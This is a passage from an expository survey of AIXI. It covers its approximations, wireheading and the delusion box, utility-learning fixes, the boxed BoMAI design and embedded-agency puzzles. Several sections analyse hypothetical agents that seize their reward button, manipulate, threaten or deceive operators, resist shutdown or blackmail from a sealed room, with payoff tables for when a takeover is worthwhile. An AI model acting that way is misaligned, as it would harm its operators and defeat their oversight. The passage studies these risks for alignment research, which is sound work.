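Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable one, and a three-card form of poker. The agent did not know the rules in advance. It matched or beat two rival learning programs wherever they could be compared, and with enough experience and search it came close to optimal play on every problem except Pacman, for which nobody knew the best policy. The experience it needed varied greatly:

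| Problem | Cycles of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

Most of these problems tested learning more than planning. Replacing the tree search with a simpler method that examines only the next action carefully hardly changed the average reward in most of them. The main exception was a game in which the agent must listen for a tiger while sitting, then stand up before opening a door. In that game, the average reward per cycle fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

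In Pacman, the agent could see only nearby walls and whatever was in a straight line from it, and it could smell food a few squares away. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. One likely reason is its short memory, since each cycle took 26 bits to record and the trees used at most the last 96 bits, less than four cycles.

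Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, because it would need far too much experience to learn such large trees. Unlike AIXI, the agent also needed an added rule to make it explore. Planning far enough ahead to see the full value of information took too much computation, so the agent sometimes acted at random. In Pacman, it acted at random almost all the time at first, and still did so about 37% of the time after 100,000 cycles.

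The experiment showed that AIXI's theory could lead to a practical algorithm, which nobody had known before. It provides little evidence about whether the approach can scale up to general intelligence, because the restrictions that made the agent feasible also removed most of AIXI's generality.

### Later approximations

Much of the later work has tried to enlarge the set of environments such an agent can learn. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) lets the trees use logical statements about the history instead of the latest bits, which makes it easier to supply background knowledge. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) calls the 2022 agent the best approximation of AIXI so far, but notes that it must fix its set of statements at the start. The 2023 agent can receive new statements while it runs.

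Other researchers have removed the search. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), the agent AIQI-CTW uses context trees but does not plan by simulating the future, so it chooses actions much faster. When both agents had a small computing budget, it did better than MC-AIXI in every experiment. MC-AIXI can still reach optimal play, but it needs orders of magnitude more computation. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions from a weighted mixture of policies and uses these predictions to avoid an exhaustive search.

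A neural network trained to approximate the universal prior could replace the trees, but a small average error in training does not guarantee good decisions. Suwandi (2026) shows in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* how large the errors can become. An environment with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, so errors there hardly affect the training average. If the average prediction loss is 0.001 bits above the ideal, all of that excess could come from this environment, where it would amount to about 1,000 bits. If the agent then enters some situations ten times as often as the policy that collected the training data, the limit rises to about 10,000 bits.

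Planning makes such errors more dangerous, because the agent prefers actions whose results the network overestimates. Suwandi proved that infinitely many environments can lead to errors of this order, and that for each of them some computable approximation of the universal mixture makes errors this large within a finite time. These are worst cases, and a network may do much better in the environments people care about. But a designer who wants a guarantee has to control both the average error and which situations the training data cover.

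### Were the blueprints any more tractable?

Researchers who proposed cognitive blueprints criticised AIXI for needing too much computation, but they did not show that their own designs would need a practical amount. Hutter had written down a complete algorithm, so readers could see the factor 2^l in its computation time. In an unfinished design, a step such as "find the relevant concepts" can require a similar amount of computation without the description showing it.

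Yudkowsky's account of thought has several steps of this kind. A mind with 10,000 concepts has 10^16 ordered combinations of four, and trying a million per second would take about 300 years. His design would avoid trying them all by using some processes to suggest promising thoughts and others to reject bad ones early, but he did not give an algorithm that does this well. He knew the amount of computation was a problem, but clustering only partly solved it, and self-improvement could help little until the AI was intelligent enough to find improvements.

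Goertzel and Pennachin had better evidence because part of Novamente ran on ordinary computers and did useful work. They hoped that conclusions from one of its methods would narrow the search for another. But methods that share a store of knowledge can also add to the possibilities each has to examine. They could find out which effect was stronger only by running the complete system.

Wang's NARS is the clearest exception. Its short cycles and limited memory keep the computation in each step small, whatever the question. Wang achieved this by giving up any guarantee of the answer's quality. NARS might never reach the one piece of knowledge that a question depends on, or might already have deleted it.

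## AIXI as a model of an agent that seizes its own reward

Nobody can run AIXI, but its equation determines what it would do. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, therefore used it to examine how such an agent would behave in the real world. Many concluded that it would take control of its own reward signal. This behaviour is called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats kept pressing a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their brains and neglected to eat.

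### Why a precise design was easier to criticise

In 2006, Yudkowsky was drafting a chapter on AI risk that attacked a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then to be rewarded whenever people were happy. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligent machine built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

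Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory, because the machine would be clever enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a picture from a face. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, had already answered a similar objection by arguing that the machine would not be making a mistake by its own standards. It would look foolish only when compared with its programmers' intentions, which its code does not contain. Nobody would correct it for making such pictures while it was too weak to make them, and by the time it could, correction would come too late.

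The argument stalled because there was no algorithm to examine. Hibbard could always say that a better implementation would avoid the problem, to which Yudkowsky could only reply that he had not seen one. Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter's was the only AI proposal rigorous enough to prevent this kind of evasion. He wanted to use AIXI as his example, but introducing it would have taken too much space, and in his experience most AI academics had trouble understanding it.

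By then he had given up his own designs. In the same message, he disowned the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and accepted that it was a legitimate example of what not to do. He later declared everything he had written up to 2002 "completely obsolete". He no longer thought the theory in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* was useful for building an AI from scratch, though he still considered it a decent hypothesis about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. The design he had meant to build therefore dropped out of discussions of AI safety, which continued to include AIXI even though nobody meant to build it.

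Both sides could also use AIXI to state the problem of goals. In October 2004, Wei Dai, a member of the same mailing lists, pointed out a gap in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will increase its expected utility. Such a proof is no help if the utility is defined wrongly, and Dai did not see how anyone could define it safely for a general AI. He called this a problem inherited from AIXI. Yudkowsky (2004), in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, replied that it was "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell", but that it was hardly fair to blame Schmidhuber for it unless he planned to build the machine.

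Hibbard eventually joined the researchers who used AIXI this way. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) compared this work to early studies of spaceflight, in which researchers worked out what physical law allowed before anyone could launch a rocket. They argued that a mathematical model can reveal a problem in a whole class of future systems that don't yet exist to be tested. They acknowledged that some experts did not expect approximations of AIXI to lead to human-level AI, but they considered the model worth studying because it was the first complete formal description of an agent that acts intelligently across many domains.

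### The argument, premise by premise

The case that AIXI would seize its reward has four steps:

1. AIXI values only the reward signal.
2. In any physical version of AIXI, something in the world produces that signal.
3. A sufficiently capable agent can come to control whatever produces it.
4. AIXI will therefore take control if it expects more reward from doing so than from doing its task.

The first step follows from AIXI's equation, which has no term for winning at chess or for what people want. Hutter made the reward part of the agent's input because he expected humans to be the environment and wanted them to "dictate what is good and what is wrong". But their judgement enters the equation only as a number.

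The second step goes beyond the equation, in which the environment is a program that prints the reward. In a real machine, the reward has to come from a sensor, a wire or a person. *Embedded Agency* (2019) imagines a button that the programmers press when AIXI does something they like. This arrangement is attractive because the programmers can leave AIXI to work out what they value instead of defining it themselves.

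However, AIXI may work out how the button works. Suppose two programs fit its history equally well, one in which reward arrives when people are satisfied and one in which it arrives when the button is pressed. Both fit because people have pressed the button only when they were satisfied. The programs make different predictions about what happens if a robot arm presses the button, and the second program's prediction is correct. An agent that learns better is more likely to discover this.

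The third step can still fail. The agent that Veness and colleagues trained on Pacman had no action that could seize control of its reward, however well it played. AIXI also eventually stops exploring, so it might never try the button. Relying on this would be unwise, because an agent that has watched other machinery may be able to predict what a button does without pressing it.

Suppose AIXI gets an average reward of 0.8 per cycle for good work, out of a maximum of 1. To take over, it would have to go 50 cycles without reward, but it would then get a reward of 1 in every cycle. If the takeover failed, the operators would switch AIXI off and it would get no further reward.

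| Horizon in cycles | Reward from working | Reward from a successful takeover | Chance of success that makes a takeover worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 50 | None |
| 1,000 | 800 | 950 | Above 84% |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 99,950 | Just above 80% |

If an attempt to seize its reward has a 70% chance of success, the agent does its job at every horizon in the table. The operators couldn't infer from this good behaviour how it would act if its chances improved. They could remove the incentive to seize the reward by giving the agent the full reward in every cycle, but the agent can't learn anything from a reward that never varies.

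An agent that seizes its reward button may not be harmless. If it has a long horizon, it has to keep its reward coming for all the remaining cycles, which gives it a reason to stop people from taking the button back. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from Yudkowsky's institute, sets reward maximisers aside in a footnote, partly because an agent that hijacks its own reward might never become superintelligent. That is plausible for an agent with a short horizon.

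### Hutter's comparison with hard drugs

Hutter anticipated part of this in his 2003 article, where he warned that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating their human teachers or by threatening them. He called this a general sociological problem that any successful AI would cause, not one specific to AIXI. If there were no humans to manipulate, he wrote, AIXI might hack into its reward directly. He thought it would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to improve its long-term survival, "just as most humans don't take hard drugs". The closing discussion in his April 2000 report covers many of the same topics but does not mention manipulation or hacking, so he evidently added the passage later.

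To warn about teachers is to accept most of the argument, because manipulating the person who presses the button is one way of controlling it. Hutter was right that the problem affects any agent that maximises a reward given by other people, not only AIXI. But he proposed AIXI as the ideal agent, and its definition gives it both the motive and the ability to seize control of its reward.

Hutter's reason for expecting AIXI to resist hacking is weaker, because his comparison leaves out an agent that hacks its reward and still maintains itself. Suppose a robot's battery lasts 100 cycles, its hardware lasts 10,000, and recharging takes no time. If the robot hacks its reward to get 1 per cycle but never recharges, it collects 100. If it works honestly for 0.8 per cycle and recharges when necessary, it collects 8,000. The robot should resist hacking if these are its only options, but it collects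 10,000 if it hacks its reward and keeps recharging.

People seldom have that third option with hard drugs, which damage the body and the judgement needed to look after it. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau pointed out in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) that a reward-seeking agent, by contrast, can alter its reward without losing its ability to reason or to receive information from the world. People also care about things a drug would destroy, such as their families, while AIXI has only its reward to lose. Hutter's comparison would hold for a robot that could read its battery level only from the reward, since overwriting the reward would leave it unable to tell when to recharge.

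### The dispute of 2012

Nine years after that passage, Yudkowsky and Hutter gave conflicting accounts of what Hutter believed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed building AI as a tool that, like a map program, shows people plans and leaves them to act. Yudkowsky replied that such proposals sound safe in English but become alarming when written as mathematics. He praised Hutter as one of the few designers precise enough to see the danger in their own work. He wrote that Hutter had realised, after talking with the institute's staff, that AIXI "would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button".

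A reader who knew Hutter asked him about this, and Hutter answered, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Yudkowsky responded that Hutter tended to "unconvince himself" of things and that people often believe they have always held their present views. Yudkowsky accepted that he might be misremembering, but he recalled Hutter responding to the concern with a variant of AIXI that discounts the future extremely steeply. It would sit in its box pressing its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. A colleague of Yudkowsky's remembered overhearing a similar conversation with Schmidhuber, who had pushed back at first and agreed later.

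None of the participants produced a record of the original conversation. Hutter's denial fits his published work, where he mentioned threats and manipulation but expected AIXI to leave its reward alone. The four steps above are also not enough to show that AIXI would kill its users. Killing them would have to bring more expected reward than deceiving them or continuing to please them, and nobody had proved what a physical AIXI would do.

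Hutter later agreed with Yudkowsky on the narrower question of reward, in a paper he co-wrote. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) states that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power to intervene in the provision of its own reward, and that this follows straightforwardly from the instruction to maximise reward.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau were the first to formalize the idea, in a model that they could apply to several kinds of agent. The 2020 paper cites their work for this conclusion. According to LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish, Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in an earlier mailing-list message.

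"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) places a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. In each cycle, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a short program. The box runs the program on whatever the environment returns, and the agent receives the result. At first the box changes nothing. It represents anything a real agent might do to its own inputs, such as rewiring a sensor or holding a picture in front of its camera.

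| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, such as AIXI | Total reward | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, judged by its observations | Shows itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Replaces the world with a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of hypotheses it can rule out | Doesn't use it consistently |

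For the reward-seeking agent, let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least P per cycle. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

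The threshold is 2/3 if honest work brings a reward of 0.5 per cycle, and about 0.91 if it brings 0.9. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but the threshold stays below 1 whenever that reward is below the maximum. A few successful experiments with the box could take the agent past the threshold.

The goal-seeking agent is more revealing because it has no reward signal. Each extra step halves the value of reaching its goal. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the observations takes two, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(2−10), or 1/256. Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't help if the agent judges success by its observations.

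Only the knowledge-seeking agent seeks contact with the real environment, because it learns nothing from observations it has chosen itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that this agent might be the best suited to general intelligence. It would be an odd choice for most purposes, because it does not try to do what people ask. Hibbard made a similar point and looked for a method that would work for agents with other aims.

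Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the code is either the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always gets a reward of 0. The reward-seeking agent, running its original code, sets its reward to 1 forever. It then gets the maximum reward exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can leave its other observations unaltered and use them to watch for threats. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its observations to fool itself, so it may first look for a safe state, which it might reach by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Unlike an addict who has lost interest in the world, both agents have reason to guard against threats.

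Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserved "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. They assumed that the agent had already explored enough to be confident that the delusion box existed. AIXI can stop exploring too soon, so with some priors it might never find the box. Ring and Orseau noted that a Gödel machine, which improves itself, would use the box too.

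### From rewards to utility functions

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011), a second paper at the same conference, proposed changing what the agent maximises. Dewey argued that agents like AIXI will find and modify the parts of their environment that produce their rewards. According to Muehlhauser and Hibbard, an agent that depended on human users for its reward would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism.

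Dewey instead proposed an agent that applies a built-in utility function to the futures it predicts. AIXI predicts the number its reward channel will deliver, so it rates a future highly if the channel is broken and stuck at 1. Dewey's agent scores that future with the utility function it has now. If the function counts healthy patients, a future in which someone has rewritten it to give every outcome the top score rates badly, because the patients are no healthier. According to *Embedded Agency*, a reward maximiser works against every attempt to stop it from wireheading, but with this change the problem "vanishes".

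That overstates the result. The goal-seeking agent also had a fixed function, but it deceived itself because the function depended only on observations. An agent can tamper with either the mechanism that does the scoring or the evidence it scores, and Dewey's change protects only the mechanism.

To protect the second, Hibbard (2011) proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the agent infer a model of its environment and compute utility from the model's state. He took the idea from his feelings about his dogs, which were out of sight but, he believed, resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs in his mental model of the world, so he had a reason to avoid any delusion that would make the model less accurate. A film also shows him false scenes, but he knows it is fiction, so it does not change his beliefs about the real world.

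In his formula, the agent first finds q, the most probable model given its history h. The utility of the history is then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), summed over the possible hidden histories z of the model

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if a patient is well and 0 otherwise, and the agent thinks the patient is 60% likely to be well. Treatment would raise that probability to 90%, giving an expected utility of 0.9. The agent could instead set a delusion box to show a healthy patient. Its model includes the box, so it knows it would see a healthy patient whether or not the patient was well. Using the box would leave the expected utility at 0.6, so the agent chooses treatment. A reward maximiser that got 1 for seeing a healthy patient would choose the box.

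It is difficult to define a patient before the agent has built its model. Hibbard suggested giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions, images and sounds, to match against structures in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He acknowledged that this could not work in arbitrary environments and that he had shown it only for two simple examples, without a general proof. He did prove that, under some common assumptions, such agents would not choose to modify their utility functions.

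The matching problem is especially hard for AIXI, which averages over programs that may represent the world in completely different ways. In the 2012 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that one could make AIXI maximise any function of its sense data but not a feature of the outside world. His test case was the Game of Life, a simulated universe of cells on a grid. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody knew how to specify an agent that would try to make gliders, a pattern that moves across the grid, without fixing in advance how it must represent that universe. Hibbard's method avoids the general problem by assuming that designers already know something about the world their agent will inhabit. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* addresses the worry that a model may be inaccurate by arguing that inaccurate models cause much simpler disasters. For example, an agent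 that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself in the head. That is true, but even with an accurate model, the designer must still specify which part of it the agent's goal refers to.

### Learning the utility function

Dewey also wanted to avoid writing the utility function by hand. His "value learner" has a set of possible utility functions, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities as it gets evidence of what people want. The value of an action a is

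V(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

where h runs over possible futures and U over the candidate functions. The agent judges each future by the functions that would be probable if that future happened.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can take a sandwich to your workplace or your home. The drone assigns a 70% probability to you wanting the sandwich at work and 30% to you wanting it at home. Delivery to the right place is worth 1 at home and 0.8 at work, which is farther away, and delivery to the wrong place is worth 0. Flying straight to work has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Asking first raises it to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86, so the drone has a reason to find out what you want.

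The drone may also have a reason to change your answer. If it can talk you into saying "home" and counts that as good evidence, it can expect a value of 1. A rule that gives no weight to answers the drone has produced by persuasion would fix this, but the rule would have to recognise every form of persuasion. *Embedded Agency* describes a more disturbing version, in which an agent gives people a drug to make its job easier, and warns generally that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked".

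*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) called some earlier suggestions, including Dewey's, speculative or vague, and offered a more concrete scheme. The agent still receives a reward signal but treats it as evidence about an unknown true utility function. A forged reward should carry no information about that function, so the agent should gain nothing by forging one. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) had taken a similar view, that reward should serve only to start the learning of values. AIXI cannot use reward this way, because value in its equation is only predicted reward.

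Later work has given such agents a more rigorous mathematical basis. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* covers a range of utility functions, including those of the knowledge-seeking agents. It also discusses the interpretation that programs that stop printing represent a chance of death, after which the reward is 0 forever.

On that reading, the scale of the rewards determines whether AIXI acts to stay alive. An agent that earns 0.8 per cycle for 1,000 cycles loses 800 by dying at the start. Subtracting 1 from every reward means that perfect work earns 0 and the same performance earns −0.2. The agent's expected total is then −200 if it lives and 0 if it dies, so it chooses to die. Although both scales rank all work in the same order, the first produces something close to Ring and Orseau's survival agent and the second produces a suicidal one.

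### A sealed room and short episodes

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter kept the reward but tried to remove the benefit of seizing it. They designed BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it tasks and rewards. BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode, which ends if the operator leaves the room.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through its operator, who cannot act there until the episode is over. By then, BoMAI has received all the reward it is designed to maximize, so taking over the world would come too late to increase that reward. The steeply discounted agent that Yudkowsky recalled similarly gives little weight to future reward, but BoMAI can still plan for a whole episode.

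The room alone is not enough, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise and may get this wrong. It might adopt a model in which events outside the room affect the current reward. Such a model could predict everything inside the room perfectly, so no evidence there would count against it. Cohen and colleagues therefore gave BoMAI a prior that penalises models for using memory. They assumed that an accurate model in which outside events affect the reward must use more memory than a perfectly accurate one in which they do not. As the penalty increases, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1.

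"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" also proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much reward as a human mentor would. At first, BoMAI often lets the mentor choose its actions, and more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. This avoids the danger of exploring by trying everything.

The safety result depends on the assumption about memory, which seems reasonable but has little evidence behind it. Cohen and colleagues studied programs that scored above the median on a public set of reinforcement learning tasks and found that memory use rose with the size of the environment. This shows that researchers can test the assumption, but not that it holds for a model of the whole world. The theorem also describes the limit of infinitely many episodes, and Cohen and colleagues gave only informal reasons to expect good behaviour before then.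 They expected BoMAI to learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

Even a BoMAI with no incentive to affect the outside world would seek the operator's approval. Asked to solve a problem, it would look for a convincing solution, which would be correct only as far as the operator could tell. Cohen and colleagues suggested using later episodes to ask for the best argument against an earlier answer. They also considered blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward, but thought the operator could defeat any such threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

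That reply understates how persuasive a very capable agent could be, although the design does reduce the problem. BoMAI has to persuade one person within one episode, and it gains nothing from what that person does afterwards. The design also prevents it from carrying out any project in the outside world itself, and BoMAI is as impractical to run as AIXI.

### Whether a trained system would want its reward

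In 2022 Cohen and Hutter, with the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, extended the argument to advanced agents that learn their goal from data. They imagined a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent can suppose that its goal is a high number on the box or a high number in front of the camera, since past data fit both hypotheses. It can easily test them by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens, and it will find that the reward matches the number the camera sees. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent has no strong built-in preference for the goal its designers intended and that it can outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it.

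Many alignment researchers doubt that this describes the systems companies train. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a trained system does not necessarily pursue reward. AIXI chooses each action using predicted reward, whereas in most reinforcement learning with neural networks, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network's parameters, strengthening whatever led to high reward. The trained network may contain no representation of the reward. A network trained to collect coins might come to pursue coins, shiny objects, or movement towards the right of the screen.

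Such a network would have no particular reason to seize the reward button. It would never have received reward for doing so, and training can strengthen only behaviour that has occurred. If it understood its situation and wanted coins, it might avoid the button, because further training on a stuck reward could change what it wanted. Hibbard's proof that agents keep their utility functions uses similar reasoning.

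This objection means we cannot assume that every system trained with rewards will behave like AIXI. A trained system could still be unsafe, since an agent that pursues shiny objects may also resist correction. Some systems could also still learn to pursue reward. If a system can represent how its training works, predicting the reward could be its most reliable way to score well on many different tasks, and training would then strengthen that habit.

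Existing failures are ambiguous on this point. Cohen and colleagues cite a collection of cases in which artificial optimisers exploited flaws in their objectives. Ring and Orseau give a simple example, a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles and learns to drive in circles. It gets a high reward without doing what its designers wanted, but it need not know that a reward exists. The argument about AIXI applies most directly to agents that choose actions by predicting their future reward, as the Pacman agent did on a small scale.

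## AIXI as an agent that stands outside its world

AIXI's equation models the agent and its environment as two separate machines. The agent sends actions to the environment, the environment sends back observations and rewards, and nothing else passes between them. In a mailing-list message of April 2002, Wei Dai described the model as two computers exchanging messages, one representing an intelligent being and the other its world. A real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world. Other things in the world can heat that computer, copy it, rewrite its memory or crush it, and the equation doesn't represent any of these events.

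Researchers call such an agent "Cartesian", after the philosopher René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside her world. Alexei sees the screen and presses the buttons, he can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can damage his brain. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same material, and no clear boundary separates her inputs and outputs from everything else. AIXI resembles Alexei, while any machine that people build will be an embedded agent like Emmy. *From AGI to ASI* calls universal AI a theoretically well-understood endpoint, but most of that understanding concerns agents like Alexei.

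AIXI is also not among its own hypotheses, because they are all programs and no program computes AIXI. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that even a computer that may revise its answer forever cannot always settle on AIXI's action, because its estimates of two equally good actions can keep switching order. If the agent may take any action within a small margin of the best, such a computer can eventually settle on one. AIXItl is computable, but it needs far more steps per cycle than it allows any policy it considers, so none of those policies has time to simulate AIXItl.

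Critics have drawn three conclusions from this, which discussions often run together:

- AIXI cannot represent its own destruction.
- AIXI cannot reason about changes to its own code.
- AIXI cannot model other agents as capable as itself.

Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, an agent could understand that an anvil would destroy it and still misjudge a game against a copy of itself.

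### A game against a copy

In 2003 Yudkowsky told the AGI mailing list that he had a task at which a human would beat an AIXItl with the same limits on time and memory. He said that the task was fair and physically possible, that it resembled real situations, and that reward alone would decide the winner.

Legg guessed that it involved Gödel's theorem. The agent might have to judge mathematical statements, including some that are true but can't be proved from a given set of axioms. Yudkowsky rejected the guess because people can't prove such statements from those axioms either. People believe the statements because they trust the axioms, partly because nobody has found a contradiction in them. AIXItl could learn to make the same judgement from its rewards, and Yudkowsky expected it to do far better at it than humans.

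His own challenge was a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With typical payoffs, the agent's reward is:

| Agent's choice | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the agent assigns probability q to the copy cooperating and assumes that its own choice does not affect q. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 1 + 4q, so defecting is better whatever q is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1. A person who knows that the other player is an exact copy can reason that both will make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then 3 each or 1 each, so the person cooperates.

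Yudkowsky called the principle behind this the Golden Law. In a May 2003 message to a different mailing list, Extropians, he stated as a fact about the world that identical or sufficiently similar decision processes give identical or correlated results, however far apart they are. The advice that follows is to choose as if you controlled the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, not only your own body's actions. He acknowledged that most game theorists disagreed. He was replying to Hal Finney, who believed that game theorists generally call cooperation irrational even though it leads to a higher payoff. Finney compared this with Newcomb's paradox, in which a person may take one box or two, but God has arranged for people who take only one to get more money. Taking both can never yield less than taking one, so on this view it is the rational choice. Finney added that the argument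 does not carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma.

Goertzel did not believe there were problems that people could solve easily but AIXI could not solve even in principle. He added that he had not thought hard about AIXI, and that anything he had missed in it revealed little about Novamente, which his team understood far better. Yudkowsky thought such an oversight would reveal a lot, because if Goertzel understood a mental ability well enough to program it, he should be able to tell at once whether AIXI's equation produced it.

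The challenge is strongest if the copies play only once. In a repeated game, AIXI can learn to cooperate without knowing anything about itself. An environment program reads the agent's action before it prints the other player's move, so "the other player does whatever I do" is a valid and very short hypothesis. Suppose both players have defected so far, and AIXI gives a probability of 0.8 to "the other always defects" and 0.2 to "the other copies me". Cooperating once costs 1 if the other always defects. If the other copies AIXI, cooperating gains 2 in every remaining round. With n rounds left, the expected gain is

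0.2 × 2n − 0.8 × 1

This is positive when n is at least 3. The copy has the same history and does the same calculation, so both cooperate in the same round, and each sees the copying hypothesis confirmed.

AIXI would then cooperate for a reason that is false in detail, since nothing copies its move. It would also have had to learn by experiment what the person worked out beforehand, and a single game with high stakes gives it no chance to experiment.

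### The anvil

In the best-known example of AIXI's trouble with its own destruction, AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the case against AIXI as a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and "Xia", an invented defender of AIXI.

AIXI has received observations in every cycle so far. A program that continues to produce observations after the anvil falls is simpler than an otherwise identical one that stops then. If the second program needs 20 extra bits, it has about a millionth of the first's weight. An agent that expects a further reward of 800 would then expect to lose about 0.0008 by dropping the anvil. Even slight curiosity about what would happen could outweigh that loss.

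Bensinger compares AIXI with someone who keeps getting burned and cut one morning while trying to make toast. That person might expect another injury from the toaster, but would hardly conclude that making toast could end the universe. AIXI would find its own end just as far-fetched, however many smaller injuries it had suffered.

AIXI can represent death in a limited sense, since some of its programs stop printing and one can interpret this as the agent's death. Bensinger replies that such a program represents the end of everything, not a world that carries on without AIXI. This difference affects what an agent can care about. Dai pointed out in 2002 that people care about events they will never see, such as what happens after they die, but AIXI's equation counts only the rewards the agent receives.

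Xia suggests giving AIXI a scanner that reports the state of its own transistors. Rob replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's reports but would still assume that it will choose its future actions by the same equation, whatever happens to the transistors.

Xia also suggests that the programmers train AIXI by punishing it slightly more the closer it gets to a cliff. AIXI would generalise from such lessons extremely well, but it might learn the wrong lesson. If a trainer's hand moves towards a button before every punishment, AIXI may correctly infer that the punishments will stop when the trainer is gone. It may also suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff, because small punishments near the edge do not rule one out.

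The strongest defense of AIXI is that a good model of physics already predicts what an anvil does. Suppose AIXI's leading hypothesis is a program that simulates the room and prints whatever signal arrives on the cable from the camera and the reward button. AIXI has seen cameras break and cables fail, so the program must predict these events correctly. When the simulated anvil crushes the equipment, the cable carries no signal. If the program prints zeros for a dead cable, AIXI expects no reward from then on and avoids the anvil. This prediction needs no extra 20 bits, because it follows from the same physics that explains everything else. The defense is weakest on what the program prints when the cable no longer exists, since AIXI has no experience of that case.

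Readers of Bensinger's post proposed ways for AIXI to get relevant experience. One imagined a single AIXI running on several machines that are in different places and share data. When one machine is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act in that place, so it can learn to protect the others. Another imagined several AIXItl agents in a room with mirrors, each able to read the others' inputs. If an anvil falls on one of them, the others see its input turn into garbage and might infer that an anvil would do the same to theirs. A critic objected that a surviving agent's own input never stops, so the destruction of another agent is just another observation. *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* supports the limited claim that such agents can learn to defend themselves in some circumstances.

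A commenter who had discussed the anvil problem with Hutter reported that Hutter did not expect it to matter in practice. He argued that an agent with a camera would see its own arm move when it acts, just as people see their hand when they write, and would gradually form a model of its hardware. Another commenter said that his children would have been killed by mistakes of this kind if their parents had not watched them, which is similar to Hutter's suggestion of a protected childhood for robots.

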